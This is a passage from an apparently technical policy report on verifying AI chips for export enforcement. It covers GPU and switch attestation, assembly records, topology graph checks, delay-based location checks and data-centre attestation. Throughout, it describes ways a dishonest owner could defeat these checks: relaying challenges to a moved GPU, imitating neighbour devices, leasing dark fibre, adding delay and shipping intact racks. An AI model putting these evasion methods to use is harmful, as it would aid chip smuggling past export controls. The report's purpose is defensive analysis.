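| No change | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Authorised swap, before the new policy | Yes | No | Fail |
| Authorised swap, after the new policy | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Unexplained swap | Yes | No | Fail |

The verifier can't distinguish an unexplained swap from an authorised one that the operator has not yet recorded, because in both cases the machine contains a genuine GPU that the policy does not list. To tell them apart, somebody has to check the repair records or ask the operator.

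### Genuine parts and the original parts

Every entry in the table's second column is "yes", so a verifier that checked only whether parts were genuine would not notice that GPU E was gone. A customer protecting data can accept that, but a check for export enforcement must detect that E is missing.

NVIDIA's published reference values support only the check for genuine parts. They describe a type of equipment, and NVIDIA deliberately leaves out serial numbers and other values specific to an individual device. Even the two NVSwitches in a tray share one CoMID. A tray built from the parts of several others would match the reference values as well as an untouched tray would. The same is true of the newer switch chip. NVIDIA lists a hash of its "instance-based hardware configuration" among the measurements but provides no reference value for it.

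The signed answers still contain enough information to recognise individual parts. Each security chip on the GB200 tray includes in its measurements its serial number and a "tray enumeration ID", which is probably the tray's position in the rack. A verifier could check these values if it had a record of the correct ones for a particular machine.

Somebody could make that record at the end of assembly by challenging every part, confirming that it is genuine, saving its identity and signing the complete list. For one GB200 switch tray, the list would have six identities. Years later, a verifier could repeat the challenges and check whether the same six parts respond. The record would be especially useful for the TPM because its response reaches the verifier by a different route. Without the record, someone could combine a TPM quote from one tray with security-chip measurements from another.

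Even a perfect match would show only that all the original parts had responded. To show that they are still connected, the verifier would need evidence about the links between the GPUs and switches.

### Who could keep the record

Export enforcement needs a record that the machine's owner can't change alone, because a record the owner controls is of little use against that owner. In the example, the owner could authorise the unexplained swap by signing a new policy that listed GPU G.

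The chipmaker is an obvious candidate to record which parts are in each machine, because it already certifies the parts' keys. On the switch tray, NVIDIA even certifies the key that the TPM uses for attestation, although it notes that the TPM's manufacturer certifies a separate key that proves ownership of the TPM. But NVIDIA can't learn which parts end up in which machine just by certifying their keys. If another company builds the server, that company is better placed to record them.

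A server builder could also issue certificates for the parts it installs. The Open Compute Project uses the term "PKI owner" for any entity that issues device identity certificates under its own root key, so the role isn't limited to chipmakers. The external roots of trust on NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray support only NVIDIA's attestation certificates, so a builder couldn't issue its own for them, but it could still sign a list of the identities that NVIDIA had certified.

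A regulator could require the exporter to file such a list before shipment. Keeping it current after the machine reached its owner would be harder. Each repair would need an amendment naming the new part and the one removed, signed by someone the regulator trusted, such as the maker's repair service. An owner who could file amendments unchecked could report a diverted GPU as broken.

Cloud companies already use similar information for their own purposes. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a cloud operator's policy can depend on whether a device came from an approved vendor, passed through the supply chain as expected and is in the right data centre. The operator can check this because it controls purchasing and installation. It can also let customers verify serial numbers to confirm that their work is running on the machine they were promised. Customers still rely on the operator to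 have accurately reported which machine that should be. An assembly record for export enforcement would likewise depend on the honesty of whoever made it.

NVIDIA may be moving towards giving whole units their own identities. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists a "Platform Identity" certificate authority, with intermediate certificates for the switch trays of the Vera Rubin rack. The name suggests that each tray has an identity separate from those of its parts. But the listing contains only certificate names and fingerprints, which do not show whether that identity is tied to a particular set of components. Neither this listing nor the GB200 switch-tray documentation describes an assembly record for export enforcement. NVIDIA or the companies that build its servers may keep assembly records, but a regulator could use them only if the companies shared them.

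## Checking fabric switches and sibling accelerators

A verifier can check whether a machine's parts are still wired together by collecting reports from the devices at both ends of each link. NVIDIA has a tool that does this for one kind of machine, the Hopper server with eight GPUs and four NVSwitches.

### Protected PCIe

The tool belongs to Protected PCIe, a confidential-computing mode that lets one customer use all eight GPUs together. GPUs on a baseboard exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs and switches. In the standard confidential mode, NVIDIA treats NVLink and the switches as untrusted, so a unit in each GPU called the copy engine must encrypt everything the GPU sends over NVLink and decrypt everything it receives. According to NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)*, sending data through the copy engine can slow some workloads.

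Protected PCIe removes the detour by treating NVLink as trusted and sending data over it unencrypted. The switches then carry readable customer data, so their firmware matters more. NVIDIA extended attestation to the switches in the same release that removed encryption from NVLink.

NVIDIA's *Architecture* breaks the tool's work into 16 steps, which come down to five:

1. The tool counts the GPUs and switches and checks that each is set up for confidential computing.
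2. It collects a signed report from every GPU and verifies the reports, either locally or through NVIDIA's remote service.
3. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the switches.
4. If the switches pass, it runs a topology check to confirm that the devices are "securely connected in the expected configuration".
5. It marks the GPUs as ready for work and prints the results.

The topology check comes last because a device's report of its neighbours is only as reliable as the firmware that produced it. By step 4, the tool has already confirmed that the GPUs and switches run genuine firmware.

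NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a successful run on a full server. The tool generates one nonce for the eight GPUs and another for the four switches. It ends with a table of five stages, the last of which is "Topology checks".

A customer who controls the virtual machine that runs the tool can rely on that table. A regulator can't, just as it can't rely on any other verifier the owner runs. Choosing remote verification doesn't solve this, because NVIDIA's service checks only the individual reports and the tool still checks the topology. To do the comparison itself, the regulator would need all 12 signed reports, made with its own nonces. NVIDIA's tool can already load reports from a file, so the evidence can be collected in one place and checked in another.

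The regulator would also need the server to be in Protected PCIe mode. This mode requires a host processor with AMD's or Intel's technology for isolating virtual machines, and all eight GPUs have to belong to a single virtual machine. An owner who had divided the server among several customers would have to interrupt their work for the check.

### Which neighbours each report lists

NVIDIA's reports identify neighbours by PDI, which NVIDIA expands as "physical data interface". Version 3.0 of its claims format has three claims about PDIs, one in the list of GPU claims and two in *nvSwitch Claims*.

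| Claim | Who reports it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| x-nvidia-gpu-switch-pdis | GPU | The PDIs of the switches it connects to |
| x-nvidia-switch-pdi | Switch | The switch's own PDI |
| x-nvidia-switch-gpu-pdis | Switch | The PDIs of the GPUs it connects to |

The driver on the server can't edit a GPU's list of switch PDIs without invalidating the GPU's signature. In a mirrored copy of NVIDIA's verifier code (version 2.6.3), the verifier reads the PDIs from the GPU's SPDM response, in the same signed block that holds the driver and firmware versions.

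However, NVIDIA marks all three claims as optional, and the previous version of the format lacks them. A regulator should treat a result without neighbour lists as incomplete, even if every other claim is good. Google Cloud's attestation interface has a record type for Protected PCIe machines. This record also contains only a list of GPU reports and a list of switch reports, so any evidence about the links has to come from inside those reports.

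A switch reports its own PDI, but no claim gives a GPU's own PDI. A verifier working from the claims can therefore match each switch on a GPU's list to a switch that answered, but it can't match the GPUs on a switch's list to the GPUs that answered.

NVIDIA does not document which PDIs the topology check compares or what makes a configuration "expected". The sample commands include no list of expected devices and set only where to verify the reports, an access key and the level of detail in the log. NVIDIA also states that users can't configure the tool's built-in policies. The tool therefore has no evident way to check that a particular server contains the specific eight GPUs it should. It can at most establish that the devices it finds form one complete fabric.

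### The check as a graph

A full check is easiest to describe as a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. Each GPU and each switch is a point, and a line joins a GPU to a switch if the two are directly connected. (One line may stand for several physical links.)

Let G be the set of GPUs that answered and S the set of switches that answered. For each GPU g, let N(g) be the set of switches in its report. For each switch s, let M(s) be the set of GPUs in its report. Assume for now that the verifier can match every PDI to a device. It can then make three tests:

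- Agreement: for every g and s, the switch s is in N(g) exactly when the GPU g is in M(s).
- Completeness: every GPU on a Hopper baseboard connects to every switch, so N(g) = S for each GPU and M(s) = G for each switch, with eight GPUs in G and four switches in S.
- Identity: G = G₀ and S = S₀, where G₀ and S₀ are the sets recorded when the machine was assembled.

An intact baseboard has 8 × 4 = 32 lines. Each line appears once in a GPU's list and once in a switch's, so the verifier compares 64 entries.

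The verifier has to know in advance that the baseboard should have eight GPUs and four switches. If it set the expected count from the devices it found, it would accept a baseboard with a missing GPU as a complete fabric of seven.

### One replaced GPU

The original GPUs are g1 to g8, and the switches are s1 to s4. A thief removes g5 and installs x, a genuine H100 from another server. When the server restarts, x connects to all four switches and reports s1, s2, s3 and s4. Each switch reports g1 to g4, x, and g6 to g8. The graph still has 32 lines, and both ends of every line agree, so the server passes the agreement and completeness tests. It fails the identity test because g5 is missing and x is not in the record. NVIDIA's tool has no record to check against, so it would presumably pass the server.

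Now suppose the owner is complicit in the theft and wants to hide it. The stolen g5 is running in a server abroad, where it connects to four other switches, t1 to t4. When the challenge arrives, the owner withholds x's report, forwards the challenge to g5 and returns g5's reply. The verifier receives valid signatures, with the right nonce, from all eight of the recorded GPUs, so the server passes the identity test. But it fails the agreement test, because g5 lists t1 to t4, none of which answered, and s1 to s4 each list a GPU whose report the verifier has not received.

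| Event | Do both ends agree? | Is the fabric complete? | Do the identities match the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| x replaces g5 and answers for itself | Yes | Yes | No |
| x replaces g5, and the owner relays answers from g5 | No | No | Yes |

Separate GPU reports could not expose this relay, but the mismatched neighbour lists do.

The check is weaker without a PDI claim for GPUs, but the verifier would still catch the relay because g5 lists the wrong switches. A regulator could partly compensate by recording the switches' lists and the GPUs' identities at assembly. A replacement GPU would then appear as an unfamiliar PDI in all four switches' lists. This works only if a GPU keeps the same PDI when the server restarts. NVIDIA says the PDIs are unique but doesn't say whether they are permanent.

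Faults can also remove lines from the graph, and the pattern of missing lines can suggest the cause. A single broken connection removes one line and leaves both devices with their others. Removing a GPU takes away all four of its lines at once, and a failed switch takes away eight. The pattern is the same for a stolen GPU and a burnt-out one, since both lose all their lines.

### Reported and authenticated neighbours

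A signature from g5 on a list containing s3 proves only that g5 put s3 on the list, not that the device at the other end of the link holds s3's private key. Whether the list is good evidence depends on how g5 learned the PDI. If the switch sends its PDI over the link in plain text, another device on the link could send the same one. NVIDIA's definitions don't cover this. Code inside the GPU determines the method, and Gu and colleagues note that most of NVIDIA's confidential-computing system is closed.

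To fool the verifier, a cheat who moved g5 would need one device beside it that imitates switches s1 to s4, and another on the original baseboard that imitates g5. Without the second device, the real switches would not list g5, so their lists would not match the one g5 signs. With both devices, the signed lists would agree even if g5 were in another country.

Building such devices would be hard because NVLink is proprietary. A reply in the developer-forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* describes similar obstacles to eavesdropping on the link. Equipment that can decode NVLink may be difficult to obtain, the circuit board would probably need modification, and the tap might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. The reply still confirms that a physical attack could expose the data, and calls the design "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". These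 obstacles give a verifier weaker protection than a key because they depend on what equipment an attacker can buy or build.

Two devices can instead authenticate each other over the link itself:

1. The GPU sends a nonce across the link. The switch returns its certificate chain and a signature that covers the nonce.
2. The switch challenges the GPU in the same way.
3. The two agree on a session key, a temporary secret that only they know, and use it to encrypt their traffic and detect changes to it.
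4. Each device puts the identity it has just verified into its own signed report.

A device imitating s3 fails at step 1 because it lacks the private key. It could try forwarding the GPU's challenge to the real s3 over the internet and passing back the signature. But the GPU and s3 would then agree on a session key that the imitator doesn't know. To continue the imitation, it would have to relay all their encrypted traffic over an internet connection, which is far slower than NVLink. A verifier could therefore ask for evidence that the link has recently worked at full speed. A successful handshake alone is weaker evidence, because an ordinary internet connection could carry its few short messages.

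Protected PCIe does not encrypt NVLink traffic, so its topology check has to rely on reported neighbours rather than on an encrypted session between GPU and switch.

### From a baseboard to a rack

The graph grows quickly with the size of the fabric. If every GPU connects to every switch chip, as on the Hopper baseboard, the graph of a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs and 18 switch chips has 1,296 lines, and that of a Vera Rubin rack with 36 switch chips has 2,592. With that many connections, some will be broken at any given time, so a verifier that required a perfect graph would reject many racks that nobody had moved or tampered with. It would need a rule for how many missing lines to tolerate and for how long. It could be stricter about unfamiliar devices, because a broken cable can't make one appear.

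NVIDIA documents less of the graph for GB200 racks than for Hopper servers. Its list of what a switch tray's parts attest to doesn't include neighbours, so a regulator would have no documented source for the switches' half of the comparison.

The verifier code contains one test that covers Blackwell GPUs as a group. It rejects a set that mixes GPUs in "MPT" mode with GPUs in "SPT" mode, apparently the settings for multi-GPU and single-GPU use. This catches a misconfigured server, but GPUs in different servers could still pass if they are all in the same mode.

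NVIDIA makes much larger claims for the Vera Rubin NVL72, which it describes as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment (hardware that protects code and data from whoever operates the machine). VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs, 36 host processors and NVLink fabric. The Vera host processor supports confidential computing, which its predecessor, Grace, does not.

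NVIDIA's technical documentation covers attestation by the new switch chip itself, but attestation of the rack as a unit is at an earlier stage. Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, gave a conference talk in June on extending the company's attestation to Vera Rubin. Their abstract calls it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches "as a unified trusted system". Another difficulty they have encountered is binding separate components into trusted subsystems to prevent relay and substitution attacks. In the Hopper example, x replacing g5 is a substitution, and g5 answering from abroad is a relay. The abstract doesn't give a method for solving these problems.

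Encrypting the links would help with binding only if the keys come from authentication between the devices. If trusted software gave all 72 GPUs the same key, someone tapping a cable would learn nothing, but a GPU could tell only that it was talking to some holder of the key, not which one. A regulator would also need a signed list of the device identities at the ends of each link.

A regulator would have more work to do to cover several makers. The graph check would be the same for any fabric, but each maker would have to report neighbours in a form the regulator could read. According to VentureBeat, AMD emphasises open standards for its competing Helios rack, including the Ultra Accelerator Link consortium's work on connecting accelerators. Nertney and Gilson mention that implementations are inconsistent across the industry and that the standards for attestation policies have gaps.

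### Accelerators that restrict their own clusters

The graph check can reveal that someone has broken up a machine, but it does not stop a stolen GPU from working elsewhere. Researchers have proposed accelerators that would control which other accelerators they work with.

One such proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues set out in a series of reports. It would place a processor that enforces agreed rules beside each accelerator, with both inside a tamper-detecting enclosure. The reports list encrypted cluster formation as a possible use. Before a group of accelerators starts work, their rule-enforcing processors would authenticate one another, check that the rules allow the group, and agree on keys. Data would leave each enclosure only in encrypted form. An outside accelerator plugged into the same switch could not read the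 group's data or send anything the group would accept.

This makes cluster membership depend on keys instead of cabling. A verifier could ask for the signed list of members and would not have to trust the switches, which would carry only encrypted data. But the encryption has to keep up with the links. On Hopper it could not do so for every workload, so NVIDIA dropped it from Protected PCIe. An encrypted fabric in Vera Rubin would suggest that the performance loss has become acceptable. However, NVIDIA is offering that encryption to protect customers' data. A regulator would also need rules about which accelerators may join a cluster, and someone with authority to set them.

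Workload certificates, which are signed records of what a group of accelerators computed, could also record the chips' identities. An ordinary check shows which devices are connected at that moment, so an owner who knows when it is coming can reassemble a machine beforehand. A workload certificate would show which chips worked together on a past job. The verifier could apply the agreement test here too. If g1's certificate lists g5 as a partner, g5 should have a certificate for the same job that lists g1. But the owner decides which certificates to hand over, so someone using a diverted GPU could withhold its certificates unless a rule required an unbroken series from each chip.

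A stricter approach is to limit which chips may connect at high bandwidth. Each accelerator would hold a signed list of permitted partners, exchange data with them at full speed, and keep every other connection slow. Developers split large training runs across many accelerators that constantly exchange results, so a GPU with only slow connections would contribute little to such a run. A thief who removed g5 could still use it to run models that fit in its memory, but could not connect it at full speed to the accelerators in another fabric.

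The speed limit for other connections would be hard to set, because it must be high enough for accelerators to load data and return results but low enough to stop an operator from building a cluster out of slow links. Training methods that exchange data less often would let such a cluster do more, so a limit that worked when the chip was sold might be too high a few years later.

Repairs would also become harder. An unrecorded replacement GPU fails the graph check, but the server keeps running and somebody can investigate. Under a membership limit, the replacement doesn't work properly until someone signs a new list. Owners as well as regulators would therefore urgently need an answer to O'Gara and colleagues' question about how to update such lists securely. If the signer is slow, refuses or goes out of business, the owner is left with a GPU that doesn't work properly. If the signing key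 leaks, whoever has it can authorise new clusters of stolen chips.

### A rack that moves intact

A smuggler can avoid breaking any of these links by taking the whole rack. If someone switches off a Vera Rubin rack, ships it to another country and restarts it with every tray in place, the keys and firmware are unchanged, and the neighbour lists still match each other and the assembly record. If the devices authenticate each other over their links, they succeed because the same devices are at both ends. A membership limit lets the cluster form at full speed because every member is on the list. To the verifier, the rack appears to have been offline for a few weeks and come back intact, as it might after a long power failure or a move to another room. Better sibling checks may make this kind of smuggling more common, because they give smugglers less reason to take racks apart.

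## Tying a verified machine to a place

An intact rack produces the same attestation responses wherever it is. To detect a move, a verifier therefore needs an anchor, which is something outside the rack whose position the verifier already knows.

An owner can fake both satellite positions and network addresses, the most obvious ways to locate a machine. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites researchers who forged GPS signals for about $200. GPS also works poorly inside data centres, and a proxy can make a machine's network traffic appear to come from another country. Two other kinds of evidence are harder to fake. One is the time a message takes to travel between the chip and a landmark server at a known location, and the other is a data centre's attestation that the machine is inside it.

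### Distance from delay

Suppose a landmark sends a challenge to a chip at distance d and starts a clock. No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, whose speed is c, so the challenge takes at least d/c to arrive and the reply at least d/c to return. If the landmark measures a total round-trip time of T, then:

T ≥ 2d/c, and therefore d ≤ cT/2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of up to 150 km. Light travels at about two-thirds of that speed in optical fibre, which reduces the limit to 100 km per millisecond. A reply that arrives after 5 milliseconds came from at most 750 km away, or 500 km if the messages travelled by fibre.

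Router queues, winding cables, the chip's own computing and any other delay make T longer and the limit looser. An owner can add delay but can't remove the travel time. A short delay therefore shows that the chip is near, while a long one could come from either a distant chip or a nearby chip on a slow connection.

The vacuum limit holds whatever equipment the owner has. The fibre limit assumes that the owner has no faster route, such as a radio or laser link, whose signals can travel at close to the speed of light in a vacuum. A cautious verifier might therefore prefer the vacuum limit, but its larger circles would leave many honest owners unable to prove where their chips are. After trying the vacuum limit on real network delays, IAPS estimated that this might happen more than half the time.

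The method predates the controls on AI chips. In *CPV*, Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot developed a delay-based check of internet users' locations, for uses such as enforcing media licences and regulating online gambling. For chips, the landmark must also verify which device replied. The reply must depend on both the chip's key and a nonce, because otherwise another computer nearby could answer in the chip's place.

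### A worked example with three landmarks

IAPS gives the example of a company that installs a controlled chip in Tokyo, with the nearest landmark in Osaka. Messages between data centres in the two cities take about 4.67 milliseconds each way, or 9.33 milliseconds for the round trip. At the speed of light in fibre, that places the chip within 933 km of the landmark, a radius that ends just short of the nearest Chinese territory. The limit would be 1,400 km if calculated with the speed of light in a vacuum, far enough to include Shanghai.

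Suppose the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The round trip to Osaka becomes 48.5 milliseconds, which at the speed of light in fibre means the chip is at most 4,848 km from Osaka. Shanghai is only about 1,360 km away, and Tokyo is also within the limit, so the verifier can't confirm that the chip is in Japan or conclude that it is in China.

Additional landmarks narrow the area because the chip must lie inside every landmark's circle. Suppose the chip is still in Tokyo, and the measured round trip is 7 milliseconds from a landmark in Sendai and 12 milliseconds from one in Niigata. The table gives approximate distances in kilometres and uses the fibre limit.

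| Possible location | From Osaka (limit 933) | From Sendai (limit 700) | From Niigata (limit 1,200) | Still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 400 | 300 | 250 | Yes |
| Seoul | 830 | 1,220 | 1,060 | No |
| Sapporo | 1,060 | 530 | 610 | No |
| Shanghai | 1,360 | 1,940 | 1,770 | No |

The machine could be in Seoul based on Osaka's measurement alone, or in Sapporo based on Sendai's alone, but the two measurements together rule out both cities. Niigata's slow reply adds no information because its circle contains all of Sendai's. The remaining area covers much of Japan's main island and no part of another country.

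### Detours and private cables

Internet routes depend on commercial agreements between networks as well as geography. On one route that IAPS traced from Moscow to New York, data travelled through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km instead of about 7,500. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart.

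Placing landmarks close to the chips reduces the problem. IAPS originally estimated that several dozen landmarks would be enough worldwide, mostly in regions near restricted countries, such as East Asia and Eastern Europe. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers. It also reports that a demonstration on H100 chips succeeded using rented Google servers, so landmarks may not need new hardware.

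Even with good coverage, it is difficult to tell which side of a border a chip is on. Gdansk in Poland and the Russian city of Kaliningrad are about 100 km apart, or one millisecond of round-trip time. A little congestion could make them indistinguishable.

One response is to estimate distance from the network's usual delays. An unsigned technical note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests that landmarks regularly time messages to each other and match each delay to a distance that about 95% of these measurements stay within. Each landmark would contact a chip about 20 times and keep the shortest delay, since congestion can only lengthen it. The verifier would flag a chip only if suspicious readings continued for hours or days.

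An estimate based on normal traffic gives smaller circles than the physical limit, but it assumes that the owner's connection is no better than other people's. An owner can lease dark fibre, a cable that carries nobody else's traffic and avoids many of the usual detours. IAPS put the cost of such a line between Gdansk and Kaliningrad at very roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Signals on a private line can travel faster than the normal-traffic estimate assumes, but not faster than light, so a verifier that suspects such a line should use the physical limit and put its landmarks closer.

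Added delay can also mislead a verifier that estimates a position from several measurements. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which attackers moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. The verifier can prevent this with a stricter rule, setting a maximum delay for each approved site and treating any slower reply as a failure to confirm the location. Adding delay then only makes the owner fail the check, but honest owners with poor connections fail too.

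The verifier also has to trust the landmarks. An attacker who takes over some of them can make them report false times. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which control of a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 km. Landmarks inside a restricted country would give more precise results but be easier for that country's government to seize.

A chip can answer a landmark only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method therefore provides little information about chips during shipping or in a warehouse. They also report that NVIDIA is developing a delay-based check that uses its own servers as landmarks. That check would have the same limitation.

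### Locating a B200 with public probes

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tested how precisely network delay could locate a rented server with a B200, an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU. Their landmarks were probes in RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices with published coordinates. The server did not answer ordinary pings, so probes around the world contacted an open network port on it and timed the reply.

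The researchers received measurements from 169 probes. They discarded one because it reported a round trip of under a millisecond from so far away that its published coordinates must have been wrong. The other 168 placed the server within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named. Using the same measurements, the researchers also rejected all 11 false locations they tested.

The 44 km appears to be the distance between the calculated position and the named site. The nearest probe gives the tightest limit. Its round trip of 0.79 milliseconds means the machine is at most 79 km away if the signal travelled through fibre, or about 118 km in a vacuum. This is precise enough to identify the country in most places, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city.

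Results were much worse where no landmark was close. In another run, the researchers timed messages to 30 landmarks from a server that was supposed to be in Sofia. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The timings ruled out decoy locations including Tokyo, Sydney and New York, but not Reykjavik. (The paper counts nine of 11 decoys rejected, but its list of 11 includes Sofia, so the count should be nine of ten.) With 167 RIPE probes, the researchers placed a server with an older V100 GPU within 270 km of its declared site, and the nearest reliable probe gave a limit of 298 km.

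Most of the decoys in the Sofia run were on other continents, so rejecting them was an easy test. For export enforcement, the size of the circle matters more than the number of decoys, because a diverted server may be just across a border.

The bigger limitation is that the measurement located whatever machine answered at the server's network address. The replies came from an open port and carried no signature from the GPU, so a dishonest provider could have an ordinary computer at the approved site answer the probes and forward the customer's work to a GPU elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay argue that their timing fingerprint of the chip solves this problem, but the timed replies did not contain the fingerprint. They store the location and fingerprint results in one certificate, which protects them from later changes but does not prove that they came from the same machine.

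The experiment also did not test deliberate evasion. It shows that public landmarks can place a network address within tens of kilometres when the provider cooperates and a probe is nearby.

### When a distant device answers

The forwarding computer at the approved site is an example of a relay, in which someone answers a challenge at one place using a genuine device at another. The signature and nonce are both correct, so the verifier needs separate evidence that the device holding the key is at the site, not just communicating with a computer there.

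Delay can provide that evidence. Suppose an owner moves a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, and leaves a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to forward messages. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur sends a nonce, which the computer forwards to Shenzhen for the chip to sign. The round trip takes at least 25 milliseconds by fibre, or 17 at the speed of light in a vacuum. A verifier that accepts only replies arriving within 3 milliseconds would therefore reject the relayed reply.

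This works only if the chip itself produces the timed reply. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which names no author, most accelerators need a host processor to run the exchange for them. If the GPU signed one message at the start and the host answered the timed challenges, the owner could leave the host in Kuala Lumpur and move the GPU. The note therefore requires that the host do nothing except pass on messages the accelerator has signed.

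If the GPU signs its timed reply, the signing time counts towards the round trip, and each millisecond adds 100 km to the distance limit calculated for fibre. Subtracting an allowance for signing would be risky, because a chip that signed faster than expected could be farther away than the calculated limit. It is better for the GPU and the landmark to agree on a temporary secret before the timing starts. The timed reply can then be a hash of the nonce and the secret, which is much quicker to compute than a signature. The GPU must keep the secret from its host, because a host that knew it could reply without the GPU.

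Even a well-designed exchange fails if the owner extracts the chip's key, because a computer with a copy of the key could stay at the approved site and answer without contacting the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel identify key extraction as a risk for delay-based checks in general.

### A data centre that vouches for its machines

The operator of a data centre knows which machines it has installed and can certify them. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a design called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) for confidential virtual machines, which are rented virtual computers whose memory the processor encrypts so that the software underneath cannot read it. The processor can attest to the code inside such a machine but not to the building it is in. The location matters to customers because processor makers do not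 claim that their encryption stops every physical attack.

DCEA combines the processor's attestation with a statement from a TPM that the data-centre operator has certified. In the simpler version, a cloud company runs the server's software, including a virtual TPM, which is a program that does the job of a TPM chip. The stronger version is for a customer who rents a whole server with a physical TPM and installs the software. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype of the stronger version on Google Cloud with Intel processors. It works as follows:

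1. As the server starts, the TPM records measurements of its firmware and operating system. An Intel feature called TXT then measures the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines), the virtual TPM and a small program that handles attestation. These measurements go into the TPM's registers 17 and 18.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key and seals it to those two registers, so that the key works only while they contain the approved values.
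3. The physical TPM signs a hash of the virtual TPM's public key. The physical TPM's own certificate leads back to the data-centre operator.
4. The confidential virtual machine puts the same hash into its attestation report, whose signature leads back to Intel.
5. The verifier checks the nonces and both certificate chains. It confirms that the two hashes match and that the TPM and the processor report consistent software.

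The main attack DCEA addresses is a relay that Rezabek and colleagues call "mix-and-match". A dishonest tenant runs the virtual machine on its own server and forwards the TPM requests to a real server in the data centre. Each signature is genuine, but they come from two different machines.

If the tenant's virtual machine reports a different virtual TPM's key, the hashes do not match. If the tenant changes the software on the data-centre server to serve outside requests, registers 17 and 18 change and the sealed key stops working. The protection therefore depends on the approved software not signing for a machine elsewhere.

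Software measurements alone can't identify a server, because two servers with identical software report identical values. Rezabek and colleagues instead use the TPM's certificate and a unique hardware identifier in the processor's report. A record of which processor shares a chassis with which TPM would let a verifier check the two against each other directly, much as an assembly record does for the parts of a switch tray.

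### What the proof assumes and what the check costs

Rezabek and colleagues mathematically prove their central claim that if a verifier accepts the combined evidence, the virtual machine and the TPM's signature came from the same physical platform. The proof covers an attacker who controls the server's software and can read, delay or change its messages. It assumes that the processor and TPM are genuine, that their makers' keys are safe, that the operator issues honest certificates, and that nobody tampers with the hardware.

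DCEA also requires someone to clear sensitive keys from hardware when it leaves the protected site, which is especially important for export controls. DCEA ties a virtual machine to a chassis, but relies solely on the operator's certificate to tie the chassis to a building. If the operator ships the complete server abroad with the keys and certificate in place, the TPM can still sign and the software measurements are unchanged, so the evidence would pass every check and give the wrong location.

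The added delay is small for a customer. The researchers ran each operation 500 times.

| Operation | Average time |
|---|---|
| Signed statement from a virtual TPM | 0.3 seconds |
| Signed statement from a physical TPM | 0.55 seconds |
| Processor attestation on Google Cloud | 0.05 seconds |
| Processor attestation on a local server | 1.1 seconds |
| Comparison of the measurements | 0.2 seconds |

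The reported total is about 0.6 seconds, which matches the figures for a virtual TPM on Google Cloud. The figures for a physical TPM and a local server add up to about 1.85 seconds, although the elapsed time may be shorter because the TPM and the processor can work at the same time. Either total is acceptable for a check made once per session.

By the same figures, a TPM's signed statement is useless as the timed reply in a delay check. At 100 km per millisecond, 0.3 seconds allows a distance of 30,000 km, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

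### When the operator is the suspect

Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre's operator as a disinterested third party. They argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue by attacking its own machines than it could gain. This assumption is reasonable when a large cloud company's customer is worried about a dishonest tenant or reseller.

Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smuggling usually runs through a shell company or distributor in a third country, which relabels the chips, ships them to China and disappears. Such a company has little reputation to protect. If it also operates the data centre, it can certify a TPM in any building or keep certifying one after the server has left. DCEA then gives a regulator no protection, because the company under suspicion signs the evidence of location.

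The design is more useful if the chips' owner rents space from an unrelated data-centre company. The landlord could then certify that a server is in its building and revoke the certificate when the server leaves. A regulator would still have to judge how independent the landlord is and whether the landlord would notice if a server were removed.

Rezabek and colleagues also suggest that a trusted authority could certify machines on a company's own premises, with tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion logs. For export enforcement, the authority could be a regulator-approved inspector. This would remove the need to trust the operator, but someone would have to visit the site and make sure nobody could remove a certified machine unnoticed.

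Delay measurements don't depend on the operator's honesty in the way its certificates do, but they can't identify a building, so each could be used to check the other. If an operator certifies that a server is in Kuala Lumpur, a nearby server at a known location can test whether it replies quickly enough to be there. The timed reply would have to use a secret tied to the certified machine, or a relay could pass both checks.

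### From one located device to its neighbours

A regulator would prefer to locate one component per rack instead of timing all 72 GPUs, but this works only when that component's location is also evidence of where the others are.

Suppose that a landmark L shows that device A is within distance R, and that A shows that device B is within distance r of itself. The direct distance from L to B can't exceed the distance by way of A:

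distance(L, B) ≤ distance(L, A) + distance(A, B) ≤ R + r

If A is within R = 79 km of the landmark and B is within r = 150 metres of A, then B is within 79.15 km of the landmark, so locating B through A loses almost no precision. Without a value for r, A's location does not limit where B could be.

A can find r by timing B's replies over their local connection. A round trip of one microsecond means B is at most 150 metres away, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. B has to answer with very little computing, because a reply that took a millisecond would loosen the limit to 150 km. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), one of the reports on the FlexHEG proposal, similarly suggests that a secure device could itself act as a landmark, and that one very close to its target could give a highly precise location.

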